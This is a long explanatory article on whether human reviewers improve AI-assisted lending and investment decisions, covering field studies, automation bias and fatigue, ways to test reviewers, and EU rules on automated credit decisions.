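The profitable soft information was specific. For example, an officer might learn that a borrower's son would help with repayments, or that a legal dispute would end within two months. The losses came partly from favouritism and from pressure to approve more loans, which the company added to by showing each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room. The researchers blame distrust of the algorithm for the losses on borrowers with other loans and on cases where officers asked for documents again. The explanation is debatable for the second group, since an officer may ask for bank statements because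 the case is doubtful.

From July 2024 the company also judged officers by how many of their loans defaulted. After that, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains, and shared origins did less damage. But officers lost more on cases the researchers link to distrust of the algorithm, and the effects of tiredness became visible.

The weak point is the estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned, because the company never made those loans. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* assumes that each borrower would have been equally likely to default on either set of terms. Liu, in a discussion of the paper, calls this the most troubling assumption. Suppose the AI recommends 100,000 yuan, the officer lends 200,000, and the borrower cannot keep up the payments. The extra lending may have caused the default, but the calculation assumes the borrower would have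 defaulted on the smaller loan too, so it leaves out much of the damage the officer did. The results were also much weaker under the assumption that borrowers would draw a fixed amount whatever their credit limit.

For privacy reasons, the lender keeps no data on applicants it refuses, so the sample contains only loans that an officer approved. The researchers say that officers rarely refuse someone the AI has approved. Liu would like to see the refusal rate. He would worry little if it were below 5%, but at 20% to 30% he thinks the comparisons would need stronger caveats. He thinks leaving out the refused applicants probably exaggerates the value of soft information and may understate the harm from favouritism and targets.

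### When disagreement helps

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment in which evaluators assessed loan applications with the help of an algorithm. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about the applicant and whether they saw an explanation of the algorithm's output. Evaluators and algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, and the size of the improvement depended on the combination of information and explanation.

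In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, an interview about this experiment, Tian Lu says that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a small number of cases in which evaluators corrected a mistake. He adds that too much disagreement made decisions worse. The article's introduction, which reports that loan officers decide better when encouraged to evaluate recommendations critically, could leave the impression that more disagreement is better.

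The useful corrections tended to come when the algorithm's reasons contradicted each other. For example, if the software listed a borrower's steady income as a strength and her unstable earnings as a weakness, an evaluator would have good cause to look again. Showing evaluators the reasons barely changed how often they disagreed with the algorithm, but they chose better cases to disagree about. The main benefit was fewer refusals of creditworthy applicants, without a significant rise in bad loans. *The Power of Disagreement* also found that evaluators who judged cases differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more, but this difference alone did not improve decisions.

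Lu and Zhang, in *1 + 1 > 2?*, report a similar result from a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators there improved most when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations. The two papers share two authors, so the second is not fully independent support for the first.

### Investment advice and share forecasts

In investing, involving a person may affect the customer more than it affects the advice. For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering whether to offer its customers investments in personal loans. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict default from seven facts, such as the borrower's income and the purpose of the loan. Then 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, first alone and then with the AI's risk rating. The bankers earned €10 for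 a correct recommendation on loans drawn at random.

After seeing the rating, the bankers agreed with the AI's investment recommendation 70% of the time. Their final recommendations were about 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With so few bankers, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 points worse to 2 points better. The bankers had little opportunity to add anything, because they saw the same seven facts as the AI and never met the borrowers.

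In the second half of the experiment, 130 customers decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans. The researchers told some that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. On the four loans where both groups got identical advice, customers followed it 79.2% of the time when they were told a banker was involved and 68.3% when they were told it came from the AI alone. Advice labelled as a banker's alone was about as persuasive as advice from the banker and AI together. In another online experiment, the researchers traced the effect to emotional trust rather than to a belief that the advice was better.

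Customers gained from this because seven of the ten recommendations were correct in both versions. But a reassuring banker would presumably make bad advice more persuasive too. A bank that keeps an adviser for this reason should check the quality of the advice separately, since customers' willingness to follow it doesn't show that it is good.

Coleman, Merkley and Pacelli (2022) found that "robo-analysts", programs that work with some human help, gave less biased share recommendations than traditional analysts and updated them more often, according to a review by Chen and colleagues. Following the programs' recommendations was also profitable in the long term. Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023) used machine learning to detect biases in analysts' profit forecasts. Tiredness affects analysts as well as loan officers, and Hirshleifer and colleagues (2019) found that analysts' forecasts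 became less accurate the more work they had already done that day.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built an AI analyst and then gave it human analysts' forecasts as an extra input. The human forecasts helped most for companies that were close to failure, had volatile profits, had rarely traded shares or drew their value from things like patents and brands. Unlike in most of the lending studies, the software produces the final forecast, so an investment firm can use what its analysts know without letting them overrule the model.

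### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from differences in what they compared. The car lender replaced people with software, while the other lending studies kept the software and tested whether people could improve on it. An underwriter can be worse than a model overall and still catch a few of its mistakes.

What the person knew matters at least as much. The car underwriters did worst on complex loans, while the suppliers did best with obscure customers. Both kinds of case could be called hard, but a car loan counted as complex if its outcome was difficult to predict from the available data. An underwriter with a complicated file from a dealership has the same problem as the software and less capacity to work through it. An obscure customer has little data on file, and a supplier who has dealt with the company for years can fill some of the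 gaps. The Chinese results fit this pattern, because officers added value with facts from conversations and lost it on borrowers with several loans, whose debts the AI could analyse better.

Liu reached a similar conclusion in an earlier study of a Chinese small-business lender, published in 2022. A machine-learning model beat the loan officers because the officers used fewer of the recorded facts, combined them too simply and gave too much weight to the striking ones. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) separated the effects of AI predictions and contextual information more cleanly, in an experiment with radiologists. The AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average, but more context about the patient did.

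How loan officers are paid can matter more than what they know. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012) paid experienced loan officers under different schemes to assess loan applications. Strong rewards for good lending made the officers screen more carefully and lend more profitably, but the effect was weaker when the reward came later. Officers on more permissive schemes also rated loans as less risky, so the pay had changed their judgement as well as their effort. An earlier version of the research, Cole et al. (2011), covered 14,675 decisions on real applications, with the pay scheme assigned at random. A bank that pays officers by the number of loans they approve may therefore find that human review adds nothing, even though it would have improved decisions under a different pay scheme.

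The type of loan also matters. Car loans are fairly standard, and a large lender has records of many similar ones, whereas small businesses vary more. Trade credit lasts only weeks and usually carries no interest. The Chinese company nearly always recovered at least the principal, partly by pressing borrowers' relatives and business contacts, so its officers could lend more than the AI recommended without losing much. A lender less able to collect its debts might lose heavily by doing the same.

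It is less certain how selective reviewers need to be in overruling the AI. Lu's evaluators gained by correcting a few mistakes, but the Chinese officers also gained on average, although the AI had recommended refusing most of the loans they approved. A half-hour interview may have given them more reason to disagree, or the estimate may overstate their gain, for the reasons Liu gives. The company's data cannot show which explanation is right, because the company never tried the AI's terms on the same kind of borrower.

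### Why override statistics mislead

The number of overrides that turn out to be right is a poor measure of a bank's reviewers, because a default can lose far more than a repaid loan earns. Take the lender from earlier in this account, which earns €500 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €9,500 on a default. If an officer approves people the model recommended refusing, and 90% of them repay, the lender still loses an average of €500 per approval (0.9 × €500 − 0.1 × €9,500). A colleague who refuses people the model recommended approving saves the lender an average of €500 per refusal, even if only 10% of them would have defaulted. The lender can't see that saving in its records, because it didn't make those loans.

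The default rate on overrides is also hard to interpret. Suppose officers approve 200 applicants whom the model had refused, with an average predicted default rate of 12%, and 16 of them (8%) default. The officers look careless compared with the model, whose approved borrowers defaulted at 4%, but they look skilled at picking the better applicants compared with the 12% prediction. The lender has still lost €60,000 on these loans, because it breaks even at a default rate of 5%. The officers' apparent skill may also be an illusion, since the model has few past cases like these and its 12% prediction may have been too high for the whole group.

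A low override rate is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the model is excellent or that reviewers accept whatever they see. Comparing officers works only if they receive similar cases, which the Chinese lender ensures by assigning applications at random. Even then, some of the difference between officers may have little to do with skill. D'Acunto, Gao and colleagues found in *Subjective Expectations and Financial Intermediation* that loan officers with different economic expectations made different decisions about the same borrower at the same time.

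### Running a randomised comparison

A firm can avoid most of these problems by running its own experiment. It has good reason to do so, because the published studies used models from 2024 or earlier. A current language model can read the notes of a half-hour interview, so the software may now be able to use some of the information that previously only officers could use.

The simplest design is to send each new application at random either to the model alone or to the model with a reviewer. The assignment has to happen before anybody looks at the case, or staff may steer the interesting ones towards a person. If the firm wants to test a new screen or a new explanation, it should randomly assign reviewers, instead of applications, to have it or not, because a reviewer who has learned something from the new tool cannot forget it for the next case. The number of reviewers then limits the precision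 of the result, since ten thousand decisions by five people are mostly evidence about those five people.

Analysts should count every application in the group to which the draw assigned it, including refusals and cases the reviewer did not reach. Otherwise a group that lends cautiously can look better than it is. Suppose each group gets 10,000 applications. The model alone makes 3,000 loans at an average profit of €450, or €1.35 million in total, and the model with a reviewer makes 3,600 at €400, or €1.44 million. The model alone earns more per loan but €90,000 less in total. The reviewers' pay, which the cost formula given earlier includes, would reverse that result if it exceeded €90,000.

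Defaults are rare, so the test needs many loans. For a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

loans, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two default rates. To detect a fall from 4% to 3%, the firm needs about 5,300 loans in each group. For a fall from 4% to 3.5%, it needs about 22,600, which many small lenders will never have.

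A lender can learn more from fewer loans by concentrating on cases where the reviewer and the model disagree. Both give an answer on every case, and when they differ, a random draw decides whose answer takes effect. A refused loan earns nothing, so the lender only has to track the loans that the draw lets through and compare their default rate with the break-even rate. It makes this comparison separately for applicants whom only the reviewer would approve and for those whom only the model would. About 190 loans of either kind give the lender an 80% chance of distinguishing a true default rate of 10% from a break-even rate of 5%.

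The same draw can choose between the reviewer's terms and the model's. That would have given the Chinese lender real outcomes in place of the assumption that Liu objects to. A lender should keep cases out of the draw if they show signs of fraud or involve a loan the borrower plainly can't afford, and the result will then not apply to those cases. Reviewers may take less care if they know the draw can cancel their decision, so the lender should compare their work during the test with their work before it.

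It helps to record the reviewer's opinion before she sees the model's answer, as the German researchers did, at least for a sample of cases. The firm can see whether she spotted a problem alone or changed her mind because of the model. The firm can also give some reviewers time to phone the applicant and give others only the file. If only those who phone do better, the firm should pay for phone calls rather than a second look at the same figures.

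An investment firm can often test whether its manager improves on a model without assigning decisions at random, because it can track the trades it did not make. It can record the model's portfolio alongside the one the manager chose and compare how they perform.

Before the test starts, the firm should write down which outcome it will judge by, which groups of customers it will compare and when it will stop. It is easy to stop too early. Jansen and colleagues compared the software's advantage in default rates on car loans just under the 125% limit with its advantage on other loans. After 12 months, the advantage was 0.4 percentage points larger on the loans just under the limit, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The difference was 4.3 points after 24 months and 8 points after 36. A lender that had ended the test after a year would have concluded that its underwriters were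 doing no harm on those loans.

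## Why reviewers miss errors and how to test them

A randomised comparison can show that a bank's reviewers add nothing, but not why. They may be tired, afraid to disagree, or limited to the figures the model already used. Each problem has a different remedy, so the bank has to find out which one it has.

### How review fails

The best-known problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. People do this partly to save effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. Credit analysts often face the same choice, because they can agree with one click but must justify an override in writing. Expertise doesn't always prevent this bias. The EDPS's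 *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, cites a study of 27 radiologists whose accuracy fell significantly when an AI system suggested the wrong reading of a mammogram.

The evidence for automation bias is weaker among experts doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Much of the positive evidence came from online workers with no stake in the task, while all four studies that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks. In finance, people have often resisted the AI's advice, like the Chinese loan officers who approved many loans that the AI had recommended refusing. But experiments may understate the bias because they usually last about an hour, while a reviewer at work may see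 hundreds of correct recommendations before a wrong one.

Fatigue is easier to measure. In *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, Baer and Schnall (2021) studied 26,501 decisions that 30 credit officers at a large bank made in March 2016 on business customers' requests for easier repayment terms. Software had already settled the straightforward requests, so the officers got the harder ones, about 46 a day each, and refused 60% of them. A typical request had a 36% chance of approval before 11 a.m. and about a 32% chance between 1 and 2 p.m. The chance of approval recovered in mid-afternoon and fell again after 5 p.m.

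Baer and Schnall estimate that the bank would have collected another $509,023 if the officers had decided every request as they did before 11 a.m. That estimate rests on only about 32 extra repaid loans and assumes that easier terms caused the better repayment, but the officers may have approved the customers who were more likely to pay. The pattern in the approvals is more convincing than the dollar figure. Tired officers fell back on the easiest answer, which at this bank was refusal. Where the easiest answer is to accept the model's recommendation, tiredness would probably make automation bias worse.

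A reviewer without independent information has little to check the model against, and an explanation of the model's output may not help. In an experiment with 220 clinicians that the EDPS describes, wrong recommendations for antidepressants did more damage when a simple explanation came with them. Some reviewers consider the available information for only one of the two outcomes. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives an example from hiring, in which a manager weighs up a successful candidate's answers but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. A lender that reviewed loan applications this way would check its rejections less carefully than its approvals, even though it is less likely to discover mistakes in rejections.

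Fear of blame can stop a reviewer from acting on a doubt. An analyst who overrides the model and approves a loan that defaults is responsible for the mistake, but she can partly blame the software if she followed its bad recommendation. Managers can make this worse. Polish job centres used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much help each jobseeker got. Advisers were allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients, staff had targets for the number of debt notices they issued, and many processed them without proper review.

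### The Joint Research Centre experiment

Some reviewers readily override the model, but in favour of the people they prefer. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half in banking and half in human resources.

For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. In the lending part, each applicant received a loan of 100 points, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 points. Applicants chose how much to repay, and on average they repaid 108 points. In the hiring part, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could.

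The researchers then built models to predict who would repay most or do the most sums. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and its predictions favoured men and Germans. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times and was paid according to how one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The researchers told those with AI which model they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

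The professionals followed fair and discriminatory advice equally often, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, while chance would have given 50%. The borrowers the bankers chose repaid 107 to 110 points on average, with or without AI, which was no better than choosing at random. The borrowers recommended by the generic model repaid 120 points, and those recommended by the fair model repaid 115. These figures probably overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers had built the models from the same applicants.

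Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. German professionals were still less likely to choose Italians, even though the model ignored nationality. The generic AI shifted choices towards men and Germans, and among male professionals it turned a preference for women into a preference for men. These results combine both professions, but the bankers showed no clear gender or nationality bias without AI, so the gender result is better evidence about hiring than about lending.

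*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that the professionals showed an aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. But discriminatory advice changed whom they chose. A review team can therefore adopt some of a model's bias even if it rejects most of the model's good advice.

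The professionals had little insight into their own behaviour. Those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely to follow it, and those who had the fair model did not rate it as fairer. A bank therefore can't learn how its reviewers use a model just by asking them. In later interviews, 13 participants saw themselves as representing their employer, and they put its interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

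The lending was a game played for a few euros, and the professionals had only the facts that the generic model used. The experiment is a reasonable test of a reviewer who only reads a file, but not of one who can also phone the applicant.

### Learning when to ignore advice

The participants were right to want feedback. *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025) compared feedback with explanations in an experiment with 1,565 online workers in the United States. In each of 16 rounds, workers saw an image of between 942 and 3,084 dots, guessed the number, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again. The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edges and scaled up the result. In most of the images the dots were denser in the middle, so its estimates were much too low.

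Some workers saw which areas the algorithm had sampled, some learned the true number after each round, some got both kinds of help and some got neither. Walter reported in The Parliament Magazine that, in an early version of the experiment, people "do not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations", even with an explanation and several rounds of practice.

In the later analysis, workers who saw the explanation did rely less on the algorithm, but their guesses got no better and may have got worse. They apparently realised the estimate was too low but had no better number to replace it with. Feedback also made workers rely less on the algorithm, and it improved their guesses. Workers who got both the explanation and the feedback were about as accurate as those who got neither.

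Ignoring the advice wasn't always the right response. In 14 of the 16 rounds, the algorithm's faulty estimate was still better than the guesses of workers who got no help. In a further test, 302 workers had both kinds of help, and in every second round they saw images on which the algorithm worked well. They followed it more closely in those rounds, so people can learn where an algorithm is reliable.

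Guessing dots is very different from lending. The workers also got feedback within seconds, whereas a lender may not see a default for a year. Banks that want analysts to learn faster can train them on old loans whose outcomes are known.

### Oversight as an excuse for bad systems

Requiring human review may do harm if reviewers often miss errors. Ben Green fears that a nominal human check makes a faulty algorithm look legitimate. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that requiring human review lets governments adopt risky algorithms without removing the risk, and makes it harder to hold agencies accountable for using them.

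Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification and evidence. Banks don't submit their models for public review, but a bank's risk committee can make the mistake Green describes if it approves a weak model because "an analyst looks at every case".

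In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise the phrase "human in the loop". Humanwashing makes a product sound better than it is, as greenwashing does, but by mentioning a person who may have no effect on the result. The paper argues that the loop is a poor metaphor. It suits a remotely controlled machine, which sends information to an operator and receives commands back, but a loan decision goes out to the applicant and doesn't return.

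Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to lose accuracy where the AI was better than the person and gain accuracy where it wasn't. Decisions can still improve with a better model even if the reviewer makes that model less accurate, so Wilson and colleagues' suggestion that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes doesn't follow. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and its accuracy with a reviewer rises from 82% to 87%. The reviewer now lowers accuracy instead of raising it, but the reviewed decisions are still more accurate than before.

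Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, replies that review can work and that firms should test it rather than abandon it. He cites a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which child-welfare workers overruled many erroneous scores. These workers screened phone calls, so they had information of their own. Walter wants a mandatory test for every high-risk use of AI that compares the results under human oversight with what would have happened without it, and he says nobody should rely on oversight that fails.

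Walter and Green give similar practical advice. Walter presents Green as wanting to abandon human oversight, but Green also asks for evidence that it works. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) asks for the same evidence from firms that claim to have a human in the loop. It proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection to judge independently.

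### Planting known errors

Airports test baggage screeners by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images, then immediately telling them whether they missed any. A bank can test its reviewers similarly by planting known errors in credit files, such as an income figure that contradicts the payslip or a credit report for another person with the same name. The bank must ensure that decisions on these test files never reach a customer.

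Suppose a bank plants 60 errors among 3,000 files and its reviewers catch 45, or 75%. With so few errors, luck could account for some of the result. A standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the catch rate, *n* the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96. Here it runs from about 63% to 84%. In the earlier cost example, the bank broke even if its analyst caught 24.5% of errors, so even the bottom of this interval would be high enough.

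The average may hide a weakness, though. Suppose 40 of the planted errors were clerical and the other 20 were bad scores for applicants unlike anyone in the training data. If the reviewers caught 39 clerical errors but only 6 bad scores, they are failing on the cases where the bank needs them most, since software could probably catch the clerical errors more cheaply.

The test should also include cases the model decided correctly, because reviewers can wrongly reverse those. In the same cost example, the model was wrong in 4% of cases, each mistake cost $30,000 and a review cost $150. A reviewer who catches 75% of the errors saves the bank an average of $900 a case. But if she also reverses 3% of the correct decisions, those new mistakes cost an average of $864 a case, and after paying for the review the bank is $114 a case worse off than with no review.

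It is hard to compare reviewers when each has been tested on only a few planted errors. If someone catches six out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 31% to 83%. The test may also overstate catch rates, because planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewers who expect a test may look harder. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI in software development, recommends measuring the catch rate over time and testing reviewers without the AI's help. If they catch many more errors when they can't see the model's recommendation, automation bias is probably causing them to miss errors when they can.

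### Blind second decisions

The bank can also send a sample of real files to a second analyst who sees neither the model's recommendation nor the first analyst's decision. If she could see the first decision, she might just agree with it. Suppose the first analysts' decisions differ from the model's recommendations in 3% of cases, and the second analysts' in 15%. The gap suggests that the recommendation, or pressure to follow it, is changing people's decisions. It doesn't show who is right, so the bank still needs to check the outcomes or have a senior panel examine the disputed files.

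Two blind analysts can also share a prejudice. To test for this, the bank can invent files and give different analysts versions that differ only in the applicant's name or nationality. It needs about 600 decisions on each version to detect a difference between approval rates of 62% and 54%, by the sample-size formula given earlier.

### Time per case and later outcomes

Most banks can log how long each review takes at little cost. In an eight-hour day, the officers in Baer and Schnall's study had about ten minutes for each request, while an analyst with 300 files has 96 seconds for each. If a careful colleague needs six minutes to read a file and the median review takes 50 seconds, the analysts cannot be reading most files properly. A long review is much weaker evidence that the analyst read carefully, since a file can stay open while they do something else. Setting a minimum review time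 would probably make this more common.

A reviewer's override rate can also show that she is missing errors. If the model is wrong in 4% of cases and she overrides it in 0.1%, she catches at most one error in 40. The errors she misses are among the cases where she agreed with the model, so Darapaneni and colleagues recommend asking reviewers for their reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements.

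If a bank can observe later outcomes, it can check whether the overrides helped. Baer and Schnall could follow refused requests as well as approved ones, because all the customers already had loans and the bank could see who paid over the next 12 months. A bank can do the same when reviewers decide on credit limits or payment holidays for existing customers. With new loans, it needs the random draw described earlier to learn about applicants a reviewer would refuse. If the bank also records the reason for each override, it can see which kinds turn out well.

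### When to redesign the review or drop it

| Test result | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch many more planted errors when they can't see the model's recommendation | Automation bias | Have them record their own judgement first, and make overriding as easy as agreeing |
| The catch rate falls late in a shift or when the queue is long | Fatigue | Give each reviewer fewer cases and more breaks |
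| Reviewers catch clerical errors but miss bad scores for unusual applicants | No independent information | Let them phone applicants and request documents |
| Analysts often disagree with the model in blind tests but rarely override it in real cases, and say managers discourage overrides | Fear of blame | Remove speed targets and stop penalising well-reasoned overrides |
| Identical files get different decisions when the name changes | Prejudice | Restrict the grounds for overriding and monitor decisions by group |

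After changing the review, the bank should test it again and compare the catch rate with the break-even rate, the catch rate at which review pays for itself, calculated using the measured rate of wrong reversals. The review is worth keeping if the catch rate's whole confidence interval lies above the break-even rate, and the bank should drop it if the whole interval lies below. If the interval includes the break-even rate, the bank needs to plant more errors before it decides. For example, if the break-even rate is 70%, catching 45 of 60 planted errors (75%) would not be enough to decide.

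Redesigning the review is pointless if the bank can't give the reviewer enough time or any new information. The bank then needs one of the other safeguards described earlier, such as a lower maximum loan. If the law requires a person to take part, the bank has to keep working on the review until it passes, or stop using the model for that decision.

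## What the law requires of people in credit decisions

No jurisdiction covered here requires a person to approve every loan. EU law in principle prohibits lenders from refusing people by software alone, but the exceptions are broad, and a lender that relies on the main one must offer a human review afterwards. UK law now permits most automated refusals with similar safeguards. US federal law entitles applicants to reasons for a refusal, but not to have a person involved in the decision. China requires banks to decide in advance which online applications their staff will check.

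### The EU's general rule

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained that the article applies if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

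The court read this right as a prohibition in principle, so it protects applicants even if they don't know about it. A lender may automate the decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

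A bank can therefore comply either by involving a person before the decision, so that it isn't solely automated, or by automating the decision under an exception and giving anyone who asks access to a person afterwards.

In either case, human review must be more than a "token gesture", according to guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the software's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. An employee who only explains decisions on request, as at some banks in the ECB's workshops, would not meet this standard.

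### When the score is itself the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned a woman whose loan application failed after SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, calling them trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information to the companies that made the decisions.

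The CJEU disagreed, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the bureau would owe the applicant no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the lender generally could not explain the score because it did not know how the bureau had calculated it.

The ruling depends on the German court's finding that a bank refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases where the score was too low. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, this finding makes the score a decision. The ruling set no percentage, so lenders have to judge for themselves how close they are to "almost all". Suppose 1,000 applicants fall below a bureau's cut-off. A bank that refuses 985 of them looks much like the bank in the judgment. One that refuses 700, after its analysts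 have read contracts and phoned employers, has a good argument that the score did not determine the outcome.

A high refusal rate is not conclusive, since careful analysts might agree with a good score nearly every time. A bank could learn more from the blind second decisions described earlier. If analysts refuse the same people without seeing the score, the bank has evidence that its reviewers are using their own judgement.

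The ruling is harder for credit bureaus to comply with than for banks. A bank can argue that it needs an automated decision to enter into a loan contract with the applicant. A bureau usually has no contract with her, so it may need her explicit consent or a national law that authorises scoring. The German court doubted that Germany's law was adequate, because it regulated the use of scores but not their production.

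### What the applicant can find out

A person can contest a decision only if she knows what it was based on. The CJEU dealt with this in an Austrian case, in which a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case, her credit score was actually good.

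According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company in this position must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few customers could understand it. The court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

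With a simple model, a lender can easily work out what would have changed the result. Suppose it refuses anyone whose estimated default probability is above 5%, and its logistic regression puts an applicant at 6%. Her total *z*, the sum of the weighted facts, is ln(0.06/0.94), or about −2.75. To be accepted, she needs a *z* no higher than ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.94. If every extra €100 of monthly income lowers *z* by 0.05, the lender can tell her that about €390 more a month would have been enough. If the model uses hundreds of decision trees, many different changes might have the same effect, and the lender has to choose which ones are useful to her.

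A company cannot refuse to explain simply by citing trade secrets. If it believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The bank's reviewer needs similar information, because if a bureau won't tell the bank what lowered a score, the reviewer cannot know whether the applicant's objection matters.

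### A broader right for consumers

Article 22 of the GDPR no longer applies once an analyst has taken a meaningful part in the decision, however much the software influenced her. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive partly closes this gap by giving consumers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness *involves* automated processing of personal data. The directive requires member states to apply the national laws implementing it from 20 November 2026.

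The directive also defines human intervention more fully than the GDPR does. The consumer can ask the lender to explain the assessment clearly, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can give her point of view and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. If the lender used automated processing and refuses her application, it must tell her about her right to human intervention. The directive does not require a different employee to conduct the review, although someone who has already refused the application is poorly placed to reconsider it.

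The new right applies to most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not to ordinary mortgages. For those, a separate directive requires only that the lender tell a refused applicant if the decision was automated, though Article 22 of the GDPR still protects mortgage applicants. The freelance translator from the earlier example would have the new right if she borrowed €20,000 for a kitchen, but not if she borrowed it for her business. The GDPR would protect her in both cases, but it would not protect a limited company.

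### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds rules about the system itself. It classes AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, apart from AI used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 concerns the provider, the organisation that develops the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
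- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank that builds its own credit model is both provider and deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

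Neither article requires a person to approve each loan. A bank could comply by having staff who monitor automated approvals and can reverse or suspend them. The Act sets stronger requirements for what a bank must give its overseers than for whether their oversight works. Awareness of automation bias, for example, is a weak safeguard, given the evidence that review may not prevent discrimination even when reviewers have been warned about it.

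These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published in July, moved the start date for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The stated reasons are the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies that will check compliance. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the amendment as a broad pause on AI regulation. That is good advice for lenders, because the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive already apply to them, whatever kind of software they use. The GDPR covers even a simple logistic regression, which may turn out not to be high-risk AI.

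Banks complained that the Act might duplicate or contradict the rules they already follow. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes detailed rules for banks, compared the Act's high-risk requirements with EU banking and payments law and published its findings in November 2025. It found no significant contradictions and concluded that the Act complements existing law, though banks might need some effort to fit the two together. It saw no immediate need to write new guidelines or revise old ones. However, compliance with banking law does not show that a bank's reviewers can do what Article 14 expects, because banking law is mainly about whether the bank gets its money back, while the Act also protects the applicant.

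### Proposed changes to Article 22

Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new text would state when automated decisions are allowed, rather than prohibit them with limited exceptions.

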